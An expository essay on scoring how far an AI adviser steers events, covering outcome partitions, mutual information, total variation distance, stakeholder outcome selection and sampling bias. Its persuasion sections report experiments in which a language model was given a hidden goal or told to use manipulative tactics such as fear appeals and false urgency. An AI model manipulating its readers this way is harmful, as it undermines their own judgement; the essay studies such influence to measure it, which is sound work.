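# Grouping outcomes by what people care about when measuring how far an AI adviser steers events

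## Why an adviser's influence cannot be scored without grouping outcomes

An AI adviser, such as a chatbot that tells patients whether to see a doctor, affects the world only through messages that people read and may act on. A robot that performs surgery is not an adviser, because it acts on the world directly. An adviser can still change a great deal, since the people who follow its advice sign contracts, release products and cast votes. Its steering, or influence, is how much the probabilities of outcomes change with the message it sends. To measure this, an evaluator compares what tends to follow one message with what tends to follow another. The comparison is useless if every difference counts, because any message, even a greeting, changes the physical state of the world.

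Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) encountered this problem in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* while trying to define an AI that changes the world very little. They point out that everything anyone does or leaves undone has a physical impact, and that the differences compound over time. In one of their examples, the atoms that make up the US president end up slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, which matters to nobody. In another, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots rather than biscuits, and Alice wins as a result. People care a lot about who wins, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to call the breakfast high impact, because many minor things could have swung such a close election.

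These cases need different remedies. For the president's atoms, someone has to decide which differences matter. For the breakfast, the evaluator has to compare probabilities estimated in advance, and in advance nobody could have said that apricots favoured Alice. (An AI that knew the voter well enough to choose apricots for their effect would be another matter.)

### How far small differences spread

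Armstrong's forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives an example close to the case of an adviser. If he thinks of the right name for a plant in his garden instead of the wrong one, the positions of atoms in the sun will differ within eight minutes. Reading an adviser's message disturbs the world at least as much as recalling a name does.

The mechanism is the butterfly effect, which *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) describes as the sensitive dependence of chaotic systems on their initial conditions. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, uses the example of billiard balls. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty in a ball's direction by roughly the distance between collisions divided by the ball's radius. If that ratio is 30, six collisions enlarge an error more than 700 million times. Palmer credits the physicist Berry with showing that the gravity of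 one electron at the edge of the observable universe makes the ball's direction completely uncertain after about 50 collisions. According to *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023), a butterfly's wing in the Andromeda galaxy does the same to a molecule of air on Earth after about 30 collisions.

A message can change whether a large event happens without changing the event's *probability*. Commenters under Armstrong's post argued about this. One imagined an oracle AI that prints only the word "YES"; the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane. Another replied with a simple model in which a hurricane comes whenever an odd number of a million small events occur. Changing one event then changes whether the hurricane comes. But if at least one of the other events is as random as a fair coin, the probability of a hurricane stays at 50%, with or without the sneeze.

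Greaves makes a similar argument in ethics in *Cluelessness*. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and so everything those children later do. The person who stops to help has no more reason to expect a given remote effect from helping than from walking on, so the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Greaves limits the argument to cases with that symmetry, and *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes that she can separate them from cases without it. An evaluator should probably not assume that every remote effect cancels.

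Advice also has effects that nobody would expect to cancel out. A third commenter changed the example so that the oracle's "YES" confirms a mathematical proof, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The adviser can foresee that consequence. Advice also acts through a human reader, and small changes in a person can have lasting effects. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that butterfly effects in the weather would cancel out once a model treats the microscopic parts as random, but that one neuron's firing could alter the rest of a person's life, for instance through a very bad decision. Working with probabilities therefore removes most of the hurricanes but keeps the foreseeable effects of advice, which a measure of steering needs to include. It does not solve the problem of the president's atoms, for which an evaluator has to group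 outcomes.

### The terms

In the patient example, the message is what the chatbot writes, such as "see a doctor today". The outcome is what happens afterwards, in as much detail as anyone cares to record, such as whether she goes, whether she recovers, and what she eats that evening. The evaluator measures influence against a baseline, which is what would happen without the adviser or with a neutral message such as "I can't help with that".

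Baselines are harder to choose than they look. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever manages to turn the AI on. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review that option along with two others, and find faults in all of them, mostly because an AI that tries to stay near its baseline may do harm in the attempt. Two of the faults carry over to someone who only wants to measure:

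- If the baseline is the world as it stood when the AI started, every later change counts against the AI, including changes that other people made.
- If the baseline is the AI doing nothing from now on, "nothing" may itself be drastic. Naiff and Goel's example is a self-driving car about to enter a curve. An adviser that falls silent halfway through a set of medical instructions is in much the same position.

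A partition is a division of all possible outcomes into groups that do not overlap and leave nothing out. For example, a school might divide exam marks from 0 to 100 into pass and fail. Each group is called a cell, and outcomes in the same cell count as the same. If the pass mark is 40, marks of 12 and 39 are both fails. Merging cells makes a partition coarser, and splitting them makes it finer. Letter grades are therefore finer than pass and fail, as long as no grade includes both passing and failing marks. In many pairs of partitions, neither is finer than the other. Sorting marks into odd and even is neither finer nor coarser than sorting them into pass and fail, because odd and even marks each include both passes and fails.

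Armstrong and Levinstein call this step coarse-graining, and would define the cells by millions if not billions of variables. Naiff and Goel conclude that a usable measure has to start from what people care about, rather than from a physical rule such as ignoring atoms and tracking only large objects. In an argument they take from Armstrong, an AI's actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, and after a billion years the orbits of the planets have shifted noticeably. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial compared with that shift.

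A stakeholder variable is an outcome variable that an evaluator picks because affected people care about its value. Examples are the result of an election and whether a patient recovers. Each stakeholder variable partitions the possible outcomes into cells, one for each value it can take.

### Three ways to put a number on a difference

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a variable, in bits. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, use the standard formula:

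H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, because each side contributes 0.5 × 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing the message tells about the outcome. With M for the message and O for the outcome, it is

I(M;O) = Σ p(m,o) log₂ [ p(m,o) / (p(m) p(o)) ]

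Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and truthfully reports how it landed. Only two combinations can occur, "heads" with heads and "tails" with tails, each with probability 0.5. Each contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5, so the report carries 1 bit. If the friend instead tosses a second coin and reports that one, all four combinations have probability 0.25, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. Touchette and Lloyd apply the formula to what a controller learns about the system it controls, treating the controller as a communication channel. An adviser can be treated the same way, with the message as the input and the outcome as the output.

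Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. A fair coin and the 90% coin differ by 0.4 on heads and by 0.4 on tails, so the distance is 0.4. Total variation distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no possible outcomes in common.

Of the two measures of influence, total variation distance compares two messages directly, or one message with the baseline, regardless of how often the adviser sends each. Mutual information compares each message with the adviser's usual mix of messages. An adviser that sends the same persuasive message every time therefore scores zero on mutual information, however many minds it changes. Its effect can be measured only by comparison with a world without that adviser.

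Both measures fail without a partition. A complete description of the world includes the message itself, on a screen and in someone's memory, so two different messages can never lead to the same complete description. The total variation distance is therefore 1 for any two messages. Mutual information equals the entropy of the message, which depends only on how varied the messages are. An adviser scores 1 bit whether it picks at random between "good morning" and "good day" or between "sign the treaty" and "declare war". Armstrong and Levinstein have the same problem when they compare the world with the AI on and the world with it off, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard information-theoretic gap between two distributions, is infinite.

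### A firm, an adviser and four outcomes

A firm asks an adviser about releasing a product. It may deploy the product or delay it, and in either case it may or may not commission an audit. The adviser sends one of two messages, each half the time. Message 1 might be that the firm's own tests look sufficient, and message 2 that someone from outside should check them. The probabilities of the four outcomes after each message are:

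| Outcome | After message 1 | After message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy without audit | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Deploy with audit | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Delay without audit | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Delay with audit | 0.1 | 0.4 |

We first group the outcomes by whether the firm deploys the product. This partition has two cells, one with the two "deploy" rows and one with the two "delay" rows. The firm deploys with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 after message 1 and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 after message 2. The total variation distance is 0, so the adviser has no influence on whether the firm deploys.

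The same four rows can also be grouped by whether the firm commissions an audit. The probability of an audit is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 after message 1 and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 after message 2. The distance is 0.6, so the adviser's choice of message strongly affects whether the firm commissions an audit.

Both results are correct. An investor who cares only about the launch date can correctly conclude that the choice of message makes no difference to it, while a customer who would suffer from an undetected flaw can justifiably say that the choice makes a large difference. It would be wrong to report the first result as "no influence" without adding "on deployment".

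Something like this can happen with real advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who must spend resources to gather information before they decide. In that model, advice that moves beliefs more strongly can weaken people's own valuable inquiries before it is precise enough to replace them. The paper recommends that evaluators track how people gather information as well as what they finally choose. An audit is a way of gathering information, so an evaluator who watched only the firm's final choice would miss the change.

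The table takes its probabilities as given. An evaluator who has to guess them faces the grouping problem again. In an example from Greaves, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and an observer knows only that each cover has a single colour. The probability of red is 1/2 if the observer gives equal odds to "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if the observer gives equal odds to ten colours. Similarly, even odds over the firm's options, "deploy" and "delay", put deployment at 1/2, but splitting "deploy" by audit and spreading the odds evenly over the three cells raises it to 2/3. It is much safer to estimate the probabilities from what people did after each message.

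Grouping outcomes by what people care about could make the score meaningful, or it could make the score circular, because the evaluator would be supplying the judgement that the measurement was supposed to produce. An evaluator could also abuse the choice of grouping without falsifying any figures. In the firm's case, an evaluator who wanted the adviser to look harmless could publish only the result for deployment, which really is zero.

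## Choosing the variables: whose concerns, and which events stand for them

Choosing the variables before seeing any results is the obvious protection against an evaluator who publishes only the results that suit them. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because people running a trial can record hundreds of outcomes and report only the flattering ones. Much of what they have learned also applies to evaluating AI advisers.

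The evaluator has to decide whose concerns count, how to find out what those people care about, which observable event will stand for each concern, how long to wait before recording it, and how many cells the data can support. It helps to make these decisions in order, because an early mistake is hard to repair. For example, if the evaluator overlooks customers at the start, no statistical method will recover the effect on them.

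### Who is affected

The simplest choice is to count only the concerns of the person who reads the message. In the patient example, this means recording whether she sees a doctor and whether she recovers. She can report both herself, so the data are easy to collect. This choice also suits an evaluator who worries mainly about manipulation, since the reader is the person an adviser would manipulate. But the reader often has less at stake than other people. If the firm's manager takes the advice to skip the audit, the customers, who never saw the message, bear most of the risk.

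The alternative is to count everyone whose situation changes when the reader acts. For health research, *Core outcome sets and trial registries* (2015) lists practitioners, patients and other users of care, researchers, funders, policymakers and those who pay. For the firm, a similar list might include customers, staff, investors and auditors. A wide list captures harm to third parties, which is often the reason for evaluating an adviser. But it also takes more work, because each group adds variables and people outside the conversation are hard to trace. It also has no natural end, because small effects eventually spread to everyone. It is probably reasonable to include only the groups for whom someone could say in advance what the advice might change.

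Small children and farm animals cannot tell an evaluator what they care about, so someone else has to speak for them. This is better than leaving them out, as long as the evaluator states who spoke for them.

### Finding out what they care about

Even experts can guess badly about other people's concerns, though guessing is easy and may be enough for a rough internal test. OMERACT, an international group that agrees on what trials in rheumatology should measure, first met in 1992 and initially worked without patients. In 2002, a workshop on the patients' perspective identified fatigue, which the specialists had left out, as a major outcome of rheumatoid arthritis. *Do patients and the public understand and feel engaged and valued* (2026) cites this case, along with a review by Dodd and colleagues, who found that outcome lists made with patients more often include effects on daily life.

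OMERACT's lists are core outcome sets, which are short lists of outcomes that every trial for a given condition should, at a minimum, measure and report. The COMET Initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials), which began in Liverpool in 2010, collects these sets and advises on making them. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) describes the problems that the sets are meant to reduce. One review of cancer trials found more than 25,000 outcomes that appeared only once or twice, and a survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials counted 2,194 different measurement scales. Researchers were also more likely to report an outcome fully if it was statistically significant. If a list exists before the trial, readers can see which outcomes are missing from the published results.

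Most developers of core outcome sets use a Delphi survey, a method that the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. It usually works like this:

1. The developers draw up a long list of candidate outcomes from published trials and from interviews with patients.
2. Participants score each outcome, often from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means limited importance and 7 to 9 means critical. They can usually propose additions.
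3. Participants see an anonymous summary of everyone's scores and score again. Two or three rounds are typical.
4. An outcome qualifies if it passes a threshold that the developers fixed in advance. A common threshold, the 70/15 rule, requires at least 70% of participants to score the outcome 7 to 9 and no more than 15% to score it 1 to 3.
5. Representatives of the groups meet to settle the final set.

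Anonymity keeps dominant people from deciding the result, and repeated scoring lets each group learn what matters to the others. The developers still have to decide how to combine groups that disagree. Suppose the firm's evaluator asks customers and investors how much an audit matters. Among customers, 80% score it 7 to 9 and 5% score it 1 to 3, so it passes. Among investors, the figures are 30% and 40%, so it fails. The evaluator will keep the audit if an outcome needs to be essential to only one group, but will drop it if the outcome must be essential to every group. The score would then omit the adviser's influence on audits.

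If everyone is pooled into one panel, the result depends on how many people come from each group. A panel of 90 customers and 10 investors gives 75% and 8.5%, which passes, while 30 customers and 70 investors give 45% and 29.5%, which fails. Williamson and colleagues mention a real panel on chronic gout with 26 rheumatologists and three people from industry. They also warn that keeping whatever any group wants can make a set too long to use. For measuring influence, though, the longer list seems less risky, because an unnecessary variable uses up some data, while a missing one can hide an effect from the only people who cared about it.

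Core outcome sets can miss the concerns of people who weren't consulted. Of 370 sets published by the end of 2019, 295 (80%) had participants from high-income countries only, according to *Inclusion of participants from low-income and middle-income countries in core outcome sets*. Recruiting from many countries does not fully solve this. The survey behind *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care* (2025) had 542 participants from 29 countries, but 69.8% of the parents had been to university or college, a higher share than in the general population. People who learn between survey rounds that most others disagree with them may also be more likely to drop out, which would make the survey overstate agreement.

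Some concerns are voted important but still go unmeasured. *Core outcome sets and trials of nutrition and metabolism interventions* (2025) describes a set called CONCISE, whose developers agreed that infection was essential but could not agree on how to measure it. Each set also covers only one condition or type of care. A chatbot that answers questions about both arthritis and elections would need many sets, and nobody has made one for most of its subjects.

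Lists set by law need no survey. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services in the EU at least once a year. It names four categories:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
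- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

An evaluator can use this list even for an adviser that the Act does not cover. A developer cannot easily dismiss it as one evaluator's taste, and it includes people who would never answer a survey, such as young children. But it lists only harms. A partition that distinguishes only kinds of harm could put "recovered in a week" and "recovered in a month" in the same cell, and so miss the large influence of an adviser that persuades sick people to see a doctor. The categories are also too broad to observe, so two evaluators could choose quite different events to represent civic discourse and both claim to have followed the list. The list also omits people outside the EU and ordinary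 concerns that nobody thought serious enough for a statute, such as whether a firm delays a product.

A legal threshold can also be unethical to reach in an experiment. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, note that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers cannot cause significant harm to volunteers to see whether an AI is capable of it, so they have to measure milder effects.

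An evaluator can combine the two sources of concerns by treating the legal categories as a minimum that no panel may vote to remove. A survey of the people affected can then add concerns the law omits and show what its broad categories mean to them. The evaluator should register the list before testing starts, and preferably survey people before they have used the adviser for long, because the adviser may change what they care about.

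### Which event stands for each concern

"Her health" is a concern, but nobody can record it without deciding what to look at. Williamson and colleagues cite a scheme by Zarin and colleagues in which a full specification has four parts. For a trial on anxiety, these might be:

- the domain, which is anxiety itself;
- the specific measurement, such as the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale;
- the metric for each participant, such as the change in score after a set time;
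- the method of aggregation, such as the proportion of participants whose score fell by more than half.

In this example the fourth part draws the cells. A patient whose score fell by 49% counts the same as one who got worse.

For an adviser, the main choice is whether to measure what people believe, intend or do, or what happens as a result. Beliefs are easy to record with a questionnaire, and they respond quickly to advice. They are also the right variable if people care about their beliefs for their own sake, as many do. Actions are closer to most other concerns. People usually care most about final results, such as who wins an election, but these have so many other causes that one adviser's effect is hard to detect.

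Persuasion researchers have not settled on a single outcome to measure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. Depending on the study, "persuasion" meant a change of attitude, support for a policy, agreement with a claim, an intention to act, how effective readers found a message, or how often people taking a quiz complied with the persuader, which was the only measure of behaviour.

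On average, the models and the humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Chance does not explain about 76% of the variation between the estimates. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the conversation format or the subject explained this variation, and none clearly did on its own. They did not test the type of outcome, so their result does not show how much of the variation comes from the different definitions of persuasion. An average over such different events is also hard to interpret.

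#### One model in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In each country, one study covered public policy, one finance and one health. Participants stated a view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, stated their view again, and then had the chance to act on it.

One group talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side but no instruction to manipulate. Another group talked to the same model with explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. A third group read flip cards that also favoured one side. These cards were the baseline, so the study measured the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading.

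Each domain offered participants one free action and one that cost money. They could agree to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, ask for a financial adviser or invest a bonus, and ask for a health adviser or give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know that when they decided. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper. "Switched sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model, and "view strengthened" covers the rest.

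| Outcome | Flip cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
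| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In public policy, both versions of the model did significantly better than the flip cards on both measures of belief and on signing, but not on donations. In finance, both did better on beliefs and on investing, but not on requests for an adviser. In health, neither version changed either action. The version told to manipulate got more people to switch sides than the cards did, but the version without that instruction was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening views.

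Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model's results in one domain don't predict its results in the others well, and they recommend testing models in the domains where people will use them. An evaluator who saw only the finance results would have concluded that the model is highly persuasive and can influence what people do with their money. An evaluator who saw only the health results might have thought it hardly does better than a set of cards, and sometimes does worse. With only the public policy results, an evaluator could reasonably have inferred that the model can get people to take free actions but not to pay, which is the opposite of what happened in finance.

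Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the cards. For the model without manipulative instructions, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both signing and donating, with confidence intervals of 1.06 to 1.48 for signing and 0.98 to 1.58 for donating. The donation estimate was less certain because donations were rarer, and recording the effect on donations as zero would be a mistake. The health baseline was also unusually strong. The cards alone got 46% of opponents to switch, compared with 31% in public policy, and people may have found the health cards convincing because they looked like reviews from other users.

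Outcomes also occurred at significantly different rates in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. These comparisons pool all three groups, including the people who read cards, so they show that people in different countries sign and pay at different rates, not whether the model influences them by different amounts.

Cut-offs defined the cells. A view counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a supporter who went from 60 to 80 counted and one who went from 60 to 79 did not. A view counted as switched if it crossed the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counted and a move from 5 to 45 did not. Any cut-off counts some changes while ignoring others of similar or greater size, and an evaluator can exploit this. The petition raises a similar issue because it always matched the participant's final side. An evaluator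 who recorded only "signed" or "did not sign" would put signatures for and against the policy in one cell, and would miss an adviser that moved people from signing for it to signing against it, or the reverse.

Counting an adviser's tactics can show whether it treats its readers honestly, but it is a poor substitute for recording what they do. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It flagged 30.3% of the responses from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the other version, yet the two versions had about the same effect on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less success.

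#### Changing minds and prompting action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) directly compares attitudes with actions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people, in conversations of about seven minutes, to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, agree to receive updates and press the button. This demands much more of participants than the anonymous signature that Akbulut and colleagues offered, although both papers call these actions petition signing.

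The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, where support for the petitions also rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

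One strategy, supplying facts and evidence about the issue, was among the most effective at changing attitudes but the least effective at getting people to sign, adding 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model mix all the others added 23.7. In both experiments, the conditions where people said they had learned more from the conversation had larger effects on attitudes, with a correlation above 0.8. For signing, the correlation was slightly negative. An evaluator who approved whichever version changed attitudes least could therefore approve one that is better at getting people to act.

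The reason may be that the two effects occur in different people. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A check suggested that a lack of room at the top of the scale did not fully explain why supporters' attitudes changed less. People who already agree with a cause may need only a prompt to act on it, and measuring their attitudes would detect almost none of that effect.

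The correlations are less conclusive than the headline suggests. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and 0.18 across eight conditions with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The participants were paid, and signing a petition takes little effort. Still, using attitudes as a stand-in for actions requires evidence that the two are correlated, and the best available experiment found none, so where people care about an action, it is much safer to record the action itself.

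### Over what period

Every event needs a time limit. "The patient saw a doctor" becomes a variable only when someone adds a limit such as "within two weeks". In the firm's example, "delay" could mean a month or forever, and an evaluator who stops watching after a week can't tell which.

Williamson and colleagues report that developers of core outcome sets often agree on which outcomes to measure but leave when to measure them to whoever runs the trial. The set for rheumatoid arthritis is an exception. It requires X-ray measurements of joint damage only in trials that follow patients for more than a year, presumably because the damage takes that long to show.

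A short period is practical because fewer other causes intervene, fewer people drop out, and the evaluator gets an answer while it can still affect a decision about the adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded signatures right after the conversation, which makes it fairly clear what caused them. But many concerns take longer to resolve. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants in the finance studies to maximise profit over five years, but could observe only how people divided an imaginary sum and whether they staked a small bonus that day, so they did not learn whether the advice would have made anyone richer.

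Outcomes measured after a long period are closer to what people care about, and they show whether an effect lasts. A change of opinion may fade within weeks, unlike a signed contract. But people drop out of long studies, and they may do so for reasons connected with the advice. If patients who followed bad advice are too ill to answer the follow-up, the adviser will look better than it is.

Different outcomes can be measured over different periods. For the patient, the evaluator could record whether she saw a doctor within two weeks and whether she had recovered after six months. The early result is still useful if the later one is never obtained. The evaluator should choose the periods, like the outcomes, before seeing the results, because a convenient deadline can hide an effect, just as a convenient cut-off can.

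### How many cells the data can support

Each variable the evaluator adds multiplies the number of cells. Two yes/no variables, such as deployment and audit, give four cells, and six give 64. *Core outcome sets for trials of interventions to prevent and to treat* (2024) describes how researchers reduced 236 treatment outcomes from published trials to 38. Even if all 38 were yes/no variables, they would give about 275 billion cells.

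Fine partitions make an adviser look more influential than it is. Suppose an adviser has no influence, so that each outcome is equally likely after either of its two messages. In a finite number of trials, chance will still make some outcomes slightly more common after one message than after the other. An evaluator who estimates mutual information from the observed frequencies will count these differences as influence. The estimate can never fall below zero, so the errors do not cancel out.

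The size of the error follows from a standard result in statistics. With N trials, multiply the estimated mutual information in bits by 2N ln 2. If there is no influence, the product approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (cells − 1)(messages − 1) degrees of freedom. The average of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so dividing by 2N ln 2 again gives the average error:

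bias ≈ (cells − 1)(messages − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With two messages and 1,000 trials, the denominator is about 1,386. Four cells give a bias of 3/1,386, or 0.002 bits, and 64 cells give 63/1,386, or 0.045 bits. The larger bias equals the mutual information when an adviser's choice between two equally frequent messages moves the probability of a yes/no outcome from 37.5% to 62.5%, so an adviser with no influence would appear to have an effect of 25 percentage points.

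Total variation distance has the same weakness. If the cells are equally likely and each message goes to half of the 1,000 trials, an adviser with no influence scores about 0.04 on average with four cells and about 0.20 with 64.

An evaluator can subtract the estimated bias, but the random variation remains. For mutual information with 64 cells, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.008 bits when there is no influence. A real shift in a yes/no outcome from 45% to 55% amounts to only 0.007 bits, so the evaluator could easily miss it.

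The formula is an approximation, and it fails in several situations:

- *Too few trials in each cell.* A common rule of thumb is to expect at least five trials for each combination of message and cell. With 64 cells, two messages and 1,000 trials the average is nearly eight, which is enough if the outcomes are spread evenly and not if most people end up in a few cells. With 10,000 cells, the formula gives a bias of 7.2 bits, although two messages can never carry more than 1 bit. The actual estimate would be close to 1 bit, because almost every trial would have a cell to itself. This is the problem of the complete description of the world again, in a milder form.
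- *Cells that never occur.* If only ten of the 64 cells are possible, the evaluator should count ten, and the bias is about 0.006 bits. Cells that can follow only one of the messages also make the formula overestimate the bias.
- *Trials that are not independent.* If 100 people each have ten conversations with the adviser, the 1,000 trials may contain little more information than 100 would. The bias is then larger than the formula suggests.
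- *Cells chosen after looking at the data.* An evaluator who tries many partitions and keeps the one with the highest score adds a bias that the formula does not include.

Shuffling the data is a more robust check because it does not rely on the approximation. The evaluator randomly assigns the recorded messages to the recorded outcomes, computes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. Any apparent influence in the shuffled data is due to chance, so the average shuffled score estimates the bias. If people had several conversations each, the shuffling has to keep each person's conversations together.

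More data also helps, but the evaluator would need 21,000 trials to bring the bias for 64 cells down to what four cells have with 1,000 trials. That is more than the 17,950 responses that Hackenburg and colleagues collected in their two experiments combined. Most evaluators will have to use fewer cells. They could score the six yes/no variables separately, with two cells each and a bias of only 0.0007 bits per variable, but they would miss any influence on which outcomes occur together. For example, an adviser might leave the numbers of launches and audits unchanged and still determine whether the audits go to the products that the firm launches.

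The other option is to merge cells, using the survey scores to decide which ones. The evaluator loses little by merging a two-month delay with a three-month delay if no group of stakeholders cares about the difference. But if customers consider the audit critical, the audit distinction should be among the last the evaluator removes, even if keeping it means collecting more data.

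## Computing the score, and what grouping does to it

Merging cells saves data, but it can also remove some or all of the influence that the evaluator set out to measure. The firm's adviser shows how much each grouping keeps. Write Y for the outcome on the finest partition that the evaluator records, which here has four cells. Mutual information then equals

I(M;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|M)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who hasn't seen the message, and H(Y|M) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has. The formula gives the same answer as the sum over combinations of message and outcome, and is easier to calculate by hand.

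### The firm's adviser in bits

For all four outcomes, the calculation has three steps:

1. Each message goes out half the time, so the overall probability of deploying without an audit is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. The other three outcomes also come to 0.25. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
2. After message 1, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Each 0.4 contributes 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.529 bits and each 0.1 contributes 0.332, which makes 1.722 bits in total. Message 2 leads to the same four numbers in a different order, so the average is also 1.722.
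3. The score is 2 − 1.722 = 0.278 bits.

For "deployed or not", the entropy is 1 bit both overall and after either message, so the score is 0. For "audited or not", the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.722 because one answer has a probability of 0.8 after either message, so the score is again 0.278.

The table adds total variation distance and one more grouping, for customers who care only whether an unaudited product reaches them.

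| Grouping | H before the message | H after it | Mutual information | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | 2 | 1.722 | 0.278 | 0.6 |
| Deployed or not | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Audited or not | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.6 |
| Deployed without audit, or anything else | 0.811 | 0.720 | 0.091 | 0.3 |

An "event" can be any set of the four outcomes. The event whose probability changes most is "no audit", which combines two outcomes. Its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the distance is 0.6.

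### Merging cells can never raise the score

None of the two-cell groupings scores higher than the full set of four outcomes. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If f(Y) is the cell that contains the outcome Y, then

I(M;f(Y)) ≤ I(M;Y)

The exact outcome determines its cell, so the cell carries no information about the message that the outcome doesn't. Merging cells can't increase total variation distance either, because that distance is the largest difference in probability across all events, and every event that the merged cells can describe was already included before the merger.

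Grouping hides influence when it merges outcomes whose probabilities change in opposite directions. The probability of deploying without an audit is 0.3 higher after message 1 than after message 2, and the probability of deploying with an audit is 0.3 lower, so merging the two cancels the changes. Merging the two "no audit" outcomes loses nothing, because each is four times as likely after message 1 as after message 2. A merger leaves mutual information unchanged only if the merged outcomes are all more likely after the same message by the same ratio. Total variation distance stays the same even if the ratios differ, as long as the outcomes are all more likely after the same message, so it sometimes stays the same while mutual information falls.

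The inequality assumes that whoever sorts outcomes into cells looks only at the outcome. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's conversation with the chatbot before recording whether the patient has recovered, and is quicker to record a recovery when the advice was good. The record then depends directly on the chatbot's messages, and the score computed from it can exceed the chatbot's real influence on the patient's health. Hiding the messages from the doctor prevents this. Correcting for sampling bias can also put estimated scores in the wrong order, because the correction is larger for finer partitions.

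#### Ceilings carry over to coarser partitions only

If someone proves that an adviser can never score more than 0.3 bits on the firm's four outcomes, the same ceiling holds for deployment, for audits and for every other grouping of those outcomes, with no need for a separate proof.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a ceiling of this kind in total variation distance. In its model, a person follows the advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If that probability is 30%, no message can move the chance of any event in that round by more than 30 percentage points from the baseline. Oberman calculates the distance on the person's action and the resulting state of the world together, so the limit also covers any coarser description of the two. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own,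 such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Real managers often respond this way, so the share of advice they follow exactly is not a safe ceiling on the adviser's influence.

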